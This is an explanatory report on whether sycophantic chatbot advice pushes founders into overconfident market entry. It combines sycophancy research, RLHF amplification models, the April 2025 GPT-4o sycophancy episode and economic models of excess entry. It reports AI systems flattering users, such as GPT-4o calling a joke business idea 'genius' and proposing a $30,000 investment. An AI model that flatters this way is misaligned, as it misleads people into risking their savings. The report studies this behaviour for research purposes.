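# Could flattering AI advice increase overconfident market entry and wasted investment?

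## What the question asks and how the answer is built

Many people thinking of starting a business now ask an AI chatbot about their idea. These chatbots tend to agree with the user. That could make some founders too confident, leading them to start businesses that have little chance of success and lose money that a franker adviser would have saved them.

A person with $60,000 in savings might ask an AI whether her plan for a café that also repairs bicycles is any good, mentioning that she has wanted to do this for years. The AI replies warmly, praising the concept, suggesting a name and offering a ten-week launch plan. Her landlord wants an answer about the lease by Friday. The praise may be right. Whether the reply harms her depends on how much it influenced her decision, what she would have done without it, and whether the café would have made money.

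No published study appears to follow founders from a flattering reply to a signed lease to a loss. Researchers have mostly measured these steps separately. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, reviewed 112 studies and found the research fragmented, with part of it coming from neighbouring subjects such as creativity and office productivity, where the participants were often not entrepreneurs. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment on flattery but still describe "very little evidence" about its consequences for decisions. Any figure for the effect on market entry is therefore inferred from results that different researchers measured on different populations, and combining those results is a likely source of error.

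### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or support a user because the user seems to want it, not because the merits justify it. A chatbot that is positive about every café plan, whoever proposes it, has an optimism tilt, which is a different fault and needs a different test. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then asked again about the same text after adding a line saying, for example, that the user wrote it or really disliked it. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and more negative when the user disliked it. Those assistants are long obsolete, but the method still applies. Our founder could submit her plan once as her own and once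 as a stranger's, then compare the feedback.

The usual explanation for flattering replies starts with how chatbots are trained. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers typically tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and scores replies accordingly. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model can learn that bias, and the adjustment can amplify it.

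Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the enlargement happens. Suppose the user holds a mistaken view, and let p be the share of the chatbot's replies that endorse it before this tuning. For light tuning of strength β, their result comes to:

change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

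Agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower. The size of the change also depends on p, the probability that the model agrees with the user to begin with. If the model nearly always corrects the user, with p at 0.05, then p × (1 − p) is about 0.05. If p is 0.5, the product is 0.25, so the same gap in scores changes agreement about five times as much. The effect seems likely to be larger for business ideas, because a model may have firm knowledge of a historical date but none about whether a café on a particular street will make money, so it could easily produce either an approving or a doubtful reply. This is an inference, since Shapira and colleagues tested factual questions. On those, public reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and mostly favoured correcting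 the user on the rest.

How strongly people prefer agreement is less settled than is usually assumed. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, but truthfulness also mattered, and no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices and found a weaker pattern. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

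They also found other sources of this pressure. Some training uses an automated judge in place of a person. In a test on one small model, grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about three points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. The largest effect came after training, when placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users may already have a record of the founder's long-standing dream when she asks for its opinion.

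### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product lasted only a few days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described a user who presented a joke business idea, which the model called "genius" and suggested investing $30,000 in. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday the 27th. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

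In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

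None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. Their approval was a poor way to detect the fault, because the fault was that the model sought approval.

After the withdrawal, Futurism reported on a user who proposed a business finding jars to fit people's spare lids and this time met some resistance from the chatbot. The episode is good evidence of how training can go wrong, but developers have replaced their models many times since then, so it is a poor guide to how much slant remains in 2026.

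### How many people ask

OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in its first notice about GPT-4o. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* now puts the number at more than a billion. Only a small part of that use concerns business ideas, but it still involves a lot of people.

The most direct count comes from *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026), an OpenAI analysis which estimates that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. The estimate is scaled up from that month's messages of more than 300,000 randomly chosen US users on consumer plans. Automated classifiers sorted the messages, and a user counted only if the messages tied that person to a business or showed them exploring a specific idea. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that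 about 29 percent of the people counted had not yet started their business, which makes roughly 1.2 million prospective founders in one month. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a large number, though the counting rule looks conservative.

Wadman put business ideation and validation at 6 percent of use among prospective founders, well behind marketing and branding at 15 percent each, so it would be wrong to assume that all 1.2 million people are asking for a verdict. The number who do ask can't be calculated as 6 percent of 1.2 million, because the 6 percent describes activity and one person may do several things. AI can also praise people who didn't ask for its opinion, for example when it helps with a draft logo.

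Founders' own accounts suggest wider use at the idea stage. Terrazas (2026), in *2026 New Business Formation*, surveyed 1,051 new business owners for the payroll company Gusto. Sixty percent had used AI to help launch in 2025, double the rate of two years earlier. Three-quarters of those, or about 45 percent of all the owners, had used it to develop business ideas.

Only 3 percent of the owners told Terrazas that they probably would not have started without AI. This counts against very large estimates of the harm, but it doesn't set an upper limit, because a founder whose confidence rose after a few kind replies may not trace her decision to them. The survey also reached only people who went ahead, so it leaves out a benefit of AI advice, which is that a chatbot may talk someone out of a bad idea.

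A reasonable minimum estimate is that 1.2 million Americans explore a business idea with ChatGPT each month. The number who ask whether the idea is good, and care about the answer, is smaller by an unknown amount. Adding the monthly figures together would count many people more than once.

### Which beliefs, and which decisions

"Overconfidence" covers several mistakes, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates using examples from a school quiz. Overestimation is believing that one's performance or chance of success is higher than it is, as when a student thinks she got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher against others than one does, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. The café owner overestimates if she gives herself an even chance of success when the true chance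 is one in four, and she overplaces if she wrongly believes that her café will be better run than the others in town.

Moore and Healy showed that the two errors often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so both estimates are pulled towards what they expected beforehand, the estimate of others more strongly. Asking founders whether they are better than their competitors is therefore no substitute for asking about their odds. Praise for her concept could raise the founder's estimate of her odds, while a remark that most cafés neglect cyclists could raise her estimate of her rank.

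The effect of flattering advice depends on which decision the founder is making as well as on what she believes. Lu and colleagues divide the entrepreneurial process into stages: finding an idea, evaluating and committing to it, gathering resources, and launch and growth. The important distinction here is between starting a venture and persisting with one. Before she signs the lease, our founder has no sales to look at, and a chatbot's opinion may be a large part of her evidence. A year later she has accounts, and she decides each month between continuing and abandonment, which means that she stops working on the venture. She can then weigh the advice against the accounts, but it can still cost her money if it persuades her to keep a failing café open until her savings are gone. By OpenAI's count, 71 percent of the people using ChatGPT for business already run one, so an estimate that looked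 only at new firms could miss a good part of the loss.

### From a reply to a loss

Flattering advice can cause harm in two ways. The more familiar is a belief shift, which is the change, in percentage points, that advice causes in a founder's estimated chance of success. The other is lost criticism, which is useful bad news a founder never receives because the adviser withholds it or replaces someone who would have given it. Suppose the café owner has a brother-in-law who once ran a restaurant and would have asked her about trade in January, but she asks the chatbot instead of him. Her estimate may stay the same when it should have fallen, and an experiment that compared the chatbot with no advice would then show no harm.

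Neither route shows up in chat records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that users sought personal guidance in about 6 percent of sampled conversations, but that transcripts could not reveal whether the chatbot had changed anyone's mind or whom the user would have asked otherwise. Whom they would have asked could matter a good deal, because in a study of personal dilemmas described in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, 11 AI models endorsed the user's position 49 percent more often than human respondents did. That study covered quarrels and moral lapses, so the figure itself does not transfer to business plans.

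The forecast needs a value for each link between the reply and the loss. One way to write it is:

net waste = N × (t × f + c) × e × L − S

Here N is the number of would-be founders who ask AI for advice. The slant, t, is how many percentage points the advice overstates their chances by, and f is the fraction of that overstatement they come to believe, so t × f is the shift in belief. Criticism that the AI leaves out would have lowered their estimate by c points. Each extra point of belief raises the probability of starting by e. L is the expected loss on each venture that an accurate forecast would have ruled out, and S is what AI advice saves through cheaper research or earlier warnings. The same calculation works for persistence, with e as the extra months of trading per point of belief and L as the loss per month.

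This example uses invented numbers to show how the result depends on the assumptions. Suppose 1,000 founders receive advice that is 20 points too favourable and absorb a quarter of that slant, which shifts their estimates by 5 points. If each point adds 0.4 percentage points to the probability of starting, 20 extra ventures open. At a loss of $10,000 each, they lose $200,000. If the advice also saves each founder $150 of research, the savings are $150,000 and the net waste is $50,000. If founders absorb only an eighth of the slant, 10 extra ventures open and lose $100,000, so the advice produces a net saving of $50,000. But if each of these more sceptical founders also has a relative who stays silent, and whose doubts would have lowered the founder's estimate by 2.5 points, the net waste returns to $50,000.

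The sign of the answer can therefore depend on quantities that nobody has measured for founders. Errors also multiply. If c is zero and t, f and e could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the gross loss could be eight times too high or too low.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the links are independent, and they may not be. Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 18 percent of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, against 9 percent where the user did not. A founder who argues with a skeptical reply may well have already decided to open. Flattery would then be most common among the people whose decisions it changes least, and the formula would overstate how much entry it adds. If founders argue because they are undecided and want someone to settle the question, the formula would understate the added entry.

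## When market entry is excessive and investment is wasted

A high failure rate among new businesses doesn't by itself show that investment was wasted, because it leaves out what the successes earn. *Is failure good?* (Knott and Posen, 2005) puts the eventual failure rate at 80 to 90 percent and notes that people tend to think of this failure as wasteful. Suppose ten people each put $100,000 into a café, eight lose everything, and the other two get back $600,000 each. Together they spent $1 million and received $1.2 million. If nobody could have known in advance which two would do well, all ten made a reasonable bet.

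Venture capital, where investors buy stakes in young companies that might grow very large, is an extreme case. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, found that about 55 percent of US startups first funded this way between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, but those produced about half of all the returns. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also compared firms backed between 1986 and 1997 with similar firms that had no venture capital. By 2007, 75 percent of the backed firms had closed, against 66 percent of the others. But the surviving backed firms employed 3.6 times as many people as all the backed firms had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed only two-thirds as many as their whole group had. Investors may simply have picked better firms, so this doesn't show that their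 money caused the growth, but it does show that a group with more failures can produce more.

### The entry threshold

A simple model separates good bets from bad ones. Let C be what a founder puts in and can't get back, including the wages she gives up. Let V be what the venture returns if it succeeds, and p its true chance of success. If a failed venture returns nothing, the expected profit is p × V − C, which is zero when

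p* = C / V

The entry threshold is the lowest true chance of success at which starting a venture pays. For a café that costs $100,000 to open and would return $500,000 if it succeeded, the threshold is 20 percent. A founder with a 25 percent chance should open it, although she will probably fail.

The "true" chance means the odds a well-informed forecaster would give beforehand, and even those may be vague. At one successful venture capital firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, the partners' scores for new investments had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns. The firm had already turned down the ideas it liked least, so the scores might have predicted returns better across all the ideas it considered. The model also includes only financial gains and losses. Our founder has wanted a café for years, and if she would knowingly accept an expected loss of $10,000 to run one, that $10,000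 isn't waste.

Now suppose that all founders overstate their chances by b. They start whenever p + b is at least p*, so ventures with true chances between p* − b and p* open when they shouldn't. If f is the number of possible projects per unit of probability near the threshold, there are f × b of these extra entrants. (This f is unrelated to the f in the earlier formula for net waste.)

Each extra entrant loses C − p × V on average, which equals (p* − p) × V. That is nothing for a project right at the threshold and b × V for the worst project that gets in. If projects lie evenly across this range, the average loss is half of b × V, and the total is

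expected loss = ½ × f × b² × V

If f is 200,000, there are 2,000 possible projects for each percentage point. A bias of 5 points then adds 10,000 entrants whose true chances of success are between 15 and 20 percent. They lose $12,500 each on average, or $125 million in total.

### Why flattery costs more on top of overconfidence

The formula squares the bias, so the cost of flattery depends on how biased founders already were. Two more points of bias add 4,000 ventures at any starting level, but the quality of those ventures varies greatly with that level.

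| Founders' error before the flattery | True chances of the 4,000 added ventures | Average result per venture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 20% | $5,000 loss | $20 million loss |
| 5 points too high | 13 to 15% | $30,000 loss | $120 million loss |
| 5 points too low | 23 to 25% | $20,000 gain | $80 million gain |

When founders judge their prospects accurately, flattery brings in projects that only just fall short, so the losses are small. When founders are already overconfident, those projects would open anyway, and flattery brings in worse ones, so the same two points cost six times as much. When founders are too timid, flattery makes them better off. The evidence that founders are overconfident therefore matters for estimating the size of the harm as well as the number of ventures.

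The 4,000 ventures in the middle row spend $400 million between them. Their average chance of success is 14 percent, so about 560 of them succeed and return $280 million. The wasted investment is therefore $120 million, not the full $400 million. Adding up everything that failed founders spent would also overstate the harm, especially if the total included founders who had good odds but were unlucky.

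Real founders don't all make the same error. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, a theoretical analysis of fallible judgment, shows that imperfect judgment alone leads to excess entry, and can do so even when every potential founder is underconfident. People who happen to overrate their idea enter the market, while people who underrate theirs don't enter and so never appear in the failure statistics. A high failure rate is therefore also weak evidence of overconfidence.

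If projects lie evenly around the threshold, the cost of flattery depends only on founders' average error, so random errors of this kind don't change it. Suppose half of founders overestimate by 5 points and half underestimate by 5 points. Flattery that raises every estimate by 2 points then costs the first half $60 million and gains the second half $40 million. The net loss is $20 million, the same as if every founder had been accurate before the flattery.

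### Business stealing

A venture can also make money for its founder but leave society as a whole worse off, because some of its income comes from sales that other firms lose. Suppose the café makes a profit of $20,000 after all its costs, mostly by drawing customers away from two nearby cafés. Those cafés lose $100,000 in sales but save $60,000 on coffee, milk and extra staff hours, so they are $40,000 worse off. If the customers are about as happy as before, the new café has cost society $20,000.

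Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when this "business-stealing effect" leads to too many firms. They compared the number of firms that enter freely with the number that a planner would choose, if the planner could limit entry but couldn't control prices afterwards. The planner wants the largest total surplus, meaning the benefit to customers plus the profits of firms. For firms selling the same product, one more entrant changes it by roughly

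entrant's profit − (price − marginal cost) × sales that other firms lose

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit and sales are in units. Firms keep entering until the first term falls to zero. At that point the second term is still positive, so the last entrants have made things worse.

The result requires that firms pay a set-up cost, that price stays above marginal cost, and that each firm sells less as more firms enter, although total output rises. If competition pushes price down to marginal cost, the sales that existing firms lose to entrants had no net value to society, so the bias toward excessive entry disappears. The model also allows fractional numbers of firms. When the number must be whole, entry can fall short of the ideal, but by at most one firm.

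Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero (2011) point out that the standard proofs also assume identical firms. This limits how far the proofs apply here, because the threshold model depends on founders having different prospects.

Mankiw and Whinston give an example of how large the excess can be. They assume a market with a straight-line demand curve in which each firm chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. Seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. With seven firms instead of three, society loses 7.8 percent of the most it could have gained from the market, and with 26 instead of eight it loses 3.8 percent. The number of surplus businesses is therefore a poor measure of social harm.

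They also proved that the loss from excess entry approaches zero as set-up costs fall to zero, provided that competition pushes prices down to marginal cost as the number of firms grows. If flattery leads someone to open a fifth web shop selling phone cases, this loss is probably small. It is larger for a fifth café on a street that can support three, because each café needs its own lease and espresso machine.

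Too many firms can enter a market even when no one is overconfident. In Mankiw and Whinston's model, founders forecast their profits correctly, and too many still enter. Flattery would add even more entrants to markets like these.

### What customers gain

Customers may also gain from a new business in ways that its owner can't charge for. Some cyclists, for example, would pay well above the menu price to have a café that also repairs bicycles. When Mankiw and Whinston allowed products to differ, this benefit from variety counteracted business stealing, and either effect could be larger. In one standard version of the model, the benefit from variety is always larger, so free entry produces too few firms. The economist Robert Barro found that for shops spread evenly around a circular city, free entry produces close to the best number.

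Some recent evidence comes from markets that AI has flooded with new products. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025. The average book was used less and rated lower, but the number of modestly used books rose and readers gained a little overall, an estimated 7 percent for 2025 in the paper's May 2026 version. Lam (2025) studied creative goods such as images and found that AI-made products crowded out other producers' work while quality and variety improved.

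These results show that customers can benefit even when the average newcomer's product is poor. They don't apply well to cafés, though. Readers can ignore a bad book, and its author may have spent only a few evenings on it. Customers can ignore a bad café too, but the savings put into it are still lost.

### Starting as an experiment

The threshold model treats starting as a single decision to spend everything, but founders can often spend a little on a test first. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of passing an early test, and a 10 percent chance of success if it passes. If it passes, it is worth $1,000 − $110 = $890 on average. If it fails, the founder stops and saves the $110. The founder should therefore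 be willing to pay up to $89 for the test, a tenth of $890, although the overall chance of success is still 1 percent.

The same reasoning could rescue our founder's plan. If her café has a 14 percent chance of success, signing the lease now means an expected loss of $30,000. She could first spend $5,000 on a market stall for the summer, and sign the lease only if the stall does well. In this example, the stall has a 40 percent chance of doing well, which would raise the café's chance of success to 35 percent. If the stall does badly, the café would certainly fail. A café with a 35 percent chance of success is worth $75,000 on average after its costs. Multiplying that by 40 percent and subtracting the cost of the stall leaves her $25,000 ahead on average. A chatbot's enthusiasm would therefore help her if it led her to try the stall first.

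That gain depends entirely on her stopping if the stall does badly. If she reports poor takings and the chatbot tells her that every great café had a slow first summer, she may open anyway. Her expected loss would then be $35,000, more than if she had never run the test. Venture capital firms are partly protected against this because they often bring in new investors who judge the business afresh at each funding round. A founder whose only adviser is an agreeable chatbot gets no such independent judgement. Flattery is likely to do more harm when she is interpreting the results of a test than when she is deciding whether to run a small one.

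Being able to quit also affects how founders' earnings should be judged. Åstebro, Herz and Nanda, in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, describe a growing body of research finding that founders do not earn the high returns economists once expected. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that such research misses the value of trying an idea and going back to a job if it fails. Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?* reports that Manso followed 5,415 Americans between 1980 and 2012. Almost 52 percent of their spells of self-employment lasted less than two years, and people who had been self-employed earned slightly more over their lifetimes than people who never had.

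Founders who return to regular jobs can earn less than similar employees for years. Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson (2022), in *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship*, used Belgian social security records to compare the two groups. Five years after returning, the former founders still earned 27 percent less. About 60 percent of the gap came from shorter hours, which the founders seem to have chosen. The rest came from lower pay rates, which Mahieu and colleagues attribute to employers' doubts about people whose business had failed. Manso found that the gap closed quickly in the United States, so the effect may depend on the country or the period.

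A pay penalty raises the entry threshold. One year after returning to employment, the Belgian founders' pay rate was 11 percent lower than that of comparable employees. For someone on $50,000, that comes to $27,500 over five years. If our founder incurs the penalty only when the café fails, her threshold rises from 20 to about 24 percent. Mahieu and colleagues suspect that most people starting a business don't know about the penalty. Even if a founder estimates her odds accurately, not knowing about it would have the same effect on her decision to enter as overestimating those odds by about four percentage points.

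### What other founders learn

Failed businesses can also benefit people who didn't invest in them. Knott and Posen tested this in banking and found that failed entrants lowered costs across the industry, and that these savings were larger on average than the entrants' losses. The University Record's *Business failures good for the economy* gives two reasons. Extra competition lowered prices and pushed established firms to cut costs, and survivors gained knowledge, trained staff and customers that the failed firms had paid for. This is the best evidence that excess entry can benefit society, but it covers one industry, and a failed bank may leave more that competitors can use than a failed café does.

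Overconfidence may also be useful. Suppose founders decide one after another whether to open on a new street. Each has some private evidence, a little more likely to be right than wrong, and can see what earlier founders decided but not why. If the first two stay away, the third should too, even if her own evidence is good, because their two decisions outweigh it. Later founders therefore can't infer her evidence from her choice, so the fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after. The street may stay empty for years because the first two founders happened to have misleading evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call this an information cascade, and note that a bias towards one's own evidence can help to prevent it.

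Bernardo and Welch (2001) modeled overconfident "entrepreneurs" who give their own evidence too much weight. These people make worse decisions for themselves, but their decisions reveal what they know. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) shows that in this model, a wrong cascade can still last forever if people are only modestly overconfident. To prevent this, some people must ignore the crowd completely. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) studies a different case, in which everyone underrates everyone else's information, and finds that a mild bias helps but a strong one does harm.

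A group doesn't need many of these people. Peres and colleagues showed that the best number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. If private evidence is right two times in three, their formula gives roughly 150 people in a group of 1,000 and roughly 400 in a group of a million. A chatbot that emboldened most of the founders in a market would create far more of these people than is useful.

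The benefit also depends on what the founder is overconfident about, because it arises when her choice reflects something she knows. A chatbot biased toward optimism encourages her whatever her evidence, so others can learn less from her decision to open. Sycophancy is slightly better, because a chatbot that agrees with what she already thinks could lead her to act on her own evidence when she would otherwise have followed the crowd. But others learn something useful from her decision only if her leaning comes from evidence, such as a count of bicycles on the street, rather than from a long-held wish to own a café.

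### When overconfident entry helps

To include these effects on other people in the threshold model, let g be the net benefit each venture brings to everyone except its founder, whether or not it succeeds. Customers' gains and useful lessons raise g, and sales taken from competitors lower it. Society's threshold is then (C − g) / V, but founders who care only about their own returns ignore g. The table covers the earlier example of the 4,000 ventures that two points of flattery add when founders are already 5 points too confident.

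| Net benefit to others per venture (g) | Society's threshold | Social result of the 4,000 ventures |
|---|---|---|
| −$25,000 | 25% | $220 million loss |
| $0 | 20% | $120 million loss |
| $25,000 | 15% | $20 million loss |
| $50,000 | 10% | $80 million gain |

In the third row, the original 5 points of overconfidence were exactly right for society because they brought in every venture with a chance above 15 percent. Flattery then causes too much entry. For society to gain from the extra ventures overall, g has to exceed $30,000, or 30 percent of the set-up cost. That seems plausible for a firm trying something that others could copy, but unlikely for a fifth ordinary café. Even where society gains, the founders still lose their $120 million, and a chatbot that misled them into entering has wronged them.

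In the forecast, the private loss per added venture, L, is (b + d/2) × V, where b is the founders' existing bias and d is the shift that the advice causes. With the figures used here, L ranges from $5,000 (5 percent of the set-up cost) if founders are otherwise accurate to $30,000 (30 percent) if they are already 5 points too confident. L would rise to $55,000 if the existing bias were 10 points, and it would be lower if founders could test their ideas cheaply and drop the bad ones. The assumption most likely to fail is that possible projects are spread evenly around the threshold. If bad ideas greatly outnumber decent ones, each extra point of confidence from flattery adds more ventures than the last, and the average added venture is worse than the formula implies.

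## How far overconfidence drives people into markets

The forecast depends partly on how overconfident founders already are, which determines the loss on each added venture, and on how much more likely they become to start a business when their confidence rises. Both are hard to measure in real markets because nobody knows a founder's true chances. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory games in which the experimenter decides how many entrants can make money.

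### The Camerer and Lovallo experiment

Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) started this line of work. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019), which tried to repeat the study, describes its rules and results. In each round, 12 to 16 people started with $10 each and learned the market's capacity, c, which was two, four, six or eight. They all decided simultaneously whether to enter. The c highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with more going to the higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out kept the $10.

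In 12 of the 24 rounds, a random draw set the ranks. In the other 12, ranks depended on skill at solving puzzles in two of the eight sessions and at answering a quiz on sport and current events in the other six. Participants learned their ranks only after the last round. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general liking for risk can't explain why they entered one kind more than the other.

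Industry profit is the sum of all the entrants' gains and losses. As long as at least c people enter, it is

industry profit = $50 − $10 × (number of entrants − c)

In a round with a capacity of four, the top four entrants gain $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant loses $10. If nine people enter, the top four gain $50 in total, the other five lose $50, and the industry breaks even. If a tenth person enters, the industry loses $10, or $1 per entrant.

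Camerer and Lovallo also varied how they recruited participants. For half of the sessions, they told people in advance that their earnings would depend on how much they knew about sport and current events, so people who thought they were good at quizzes could volunteer.

| Sessions | Average profit, random ranks | Average profit, skill ranks | Extra entrants per round with skill ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
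| All | $16.87 | −$1.56 | 1.8 |
| No advance notice of the quiz | $19.79 | $10.83 | 0.9 |
| Advance notice of the quiz | $13.96 | −$13.13 | 2.7 |

The last column comes from the profit formula, in which each extra entrant costs the industry $10. More people entered when profits depended on skill, but entrants still made money as a group in the sessions where participants were not told in advance that skill would matter. Entrants lost money as a group only in the sessions where participants had volunteered for a test of their own knowledge.

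Camerer and Lovallo asked everyone to forecast the number of entrants, to check whether people entered because they underestimated how many others would. Most people's forecasts were about right. Someone who forecast ten entrants for four places expected the average entrant to lose a dollar. If she entered anyway, she must have expected to do better than average.

Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake in the volunteer sessions reference-group neglect, which means failing to allow for the fact that competitors also chose to enter because they think they are good. A woman who knows more about sport than three-quarters of the population would expect about three people to beat her in an ordinary group of 14. She would then come fourth and earn $5 if the capacity is four. But if the other 13 people also answered an advertisement for sports fans and are as good as she is, about half of them will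 beat her. If they all enter, she will probably come seventh or eighth and lose $10. She can make this mistake even if her opinion of her own knowledge is accurate.

Our café owner could make this mistake too. She may be the best cook in her office, but the people running the other cafés in town were probably the best cooks in theirs. A chatbot that praises her recipes, even truthfully, doesn't help her judge how she compares with them.

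### Attempts to repeat the result

Camerer and Lovallo used only men in six of their eight sessions. Danková and Servátka ran the game again with both sexes, first with 118 people in New Zealand and then with 112 in the Czech Republic. In the second experiment, participants added up numbers instead of taking the quiz, because earlier research had found that men and women add equally well.

Neither experiment reproduced the main result. Skill ranking added about 0.5 entrants per round in New Zealand and 0.3 in the Czech Republic, compared with 1.8 in the original, and neither difference in profits was statistically significant. Advance notice of the quiz didn't produce losses either. In New Zealand, the groups who had notice earned an average of $28.54 per round when skill counted.

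Women in New Zealand entered 27 percent of the time when they knew about the quiz in advance and 43 percent when they didn't. Men entered 48 and 45 percent of the time. The women who volunteered for the quiz sessions also scored lower than the men who did, so it made sense for them to enter less often. This difference between the sexes disappeared when the task was addition.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding doesn't hold for a mixed population, but gender is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the original result came from men's overconfidence, men in the new experiments should have responded more strongly to skill ranking than women, and there was no clear sign of this in either country. The new samples also came from different countries, some twenty years later. The original had only eight groups, so its large effect may be partly luck and is safer to treat as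 the top of a range. Skill ranking drew in about 12 more of every 100 participants in the original, and between two and four more in the repeats.

### Easy and hard markets

Moore and Healy found that people taking quizzes tend to rank themselves too high when the quiz is easy and too low when it is hard. If the same is true in business, we would expect too many people to enter markets that look easy and too few to enter markets that look hard.

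*Overconfidence* (Collins) summarises the experiments in *Overconfidence and underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) and *What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) as finding excess entry only where the industry looked easy to compete in, and too little entry where it looked difficult. Moore and Cain's participants received full feedback over 12 rounds, more chances to learn than most founders get, and still crowded into the easy contests.

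*What Competition?* also covered real founders and working professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it. Both groups based their explanations mainly on their own competence, or lack of it, and gave little thought to how strong the competition was. Some who stayed out may therefore have made the same mistake in the opposite direction, considering how hard the business would be for them but forgetting that it would be hard for everyone else.

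In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2015) examined which kind of overconfidence leads people to enter markets. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, then asked each person to choose one to compete on. One contest had a $90 prize and the other $45, and a higher rank improved the chance of winning. Two-thirds chose the easy quiz, and it made little difference whether it carried the larger prize. Entering the easy contest was worth $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for the hard one. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have done better in the hard one.

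On the easy quiz, participants got about seven questions out of ten right and guessed that they had got about six. But they underestimated other people's scores by more, so they thought they were ahead. Their belief that they ranked above others predicted their choice of contest better than their estimate of their own score did. In a second experiment, the belief about rank again predicted the choice, but the score estimate did not.

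The second experiment let people decline both contests, and only 15 percent did. Cain and colleagues also made half of the participants estimate their rivals' scores and choices before deciding. This had no effect: 65 percent of that half chose the easy quiz, against 64 percent of the rest. A chatbot that ends its praise with "have you considered your competitors?" is therefore unlikely to help much. Specific facts might help, because Moore and Small (2007) found that such errors shrink when people learn how others actually performed. A list of the cafés that have closed on her street would probably help our founder more than a general reminder about competitors.

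Cain and colleagues also asked 277 people at a US university to rate 118 industries by how well they understood what it takes to succeed in them, then compared the ratings with business records of new firms. Industries that looked easier had higher entry rates, even after allowing for the barriers to entry that the raters perceived. Eating and drinking places were among the four easiest, with 446 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, while banks and similar institutions were among the ten hardest, with 113. The pattern is loose, though, since metal mining was also near the hard end and had 426. High entry also isn't necessarily excess entry, and the raters weren't the people starting the firms.

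Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008), in *Market entry decisions*, reached the opposite conclusion about which belief matters. Confidence in one's own ability drove excess entry, whether or not people thought they were better than others. The researchers altered the confidence of 96 participants, who then played 24 rounds of a game about opening restaurants, as Medical Xpress (2008) describes it. Skill affected the payoffs in half of the rounds.

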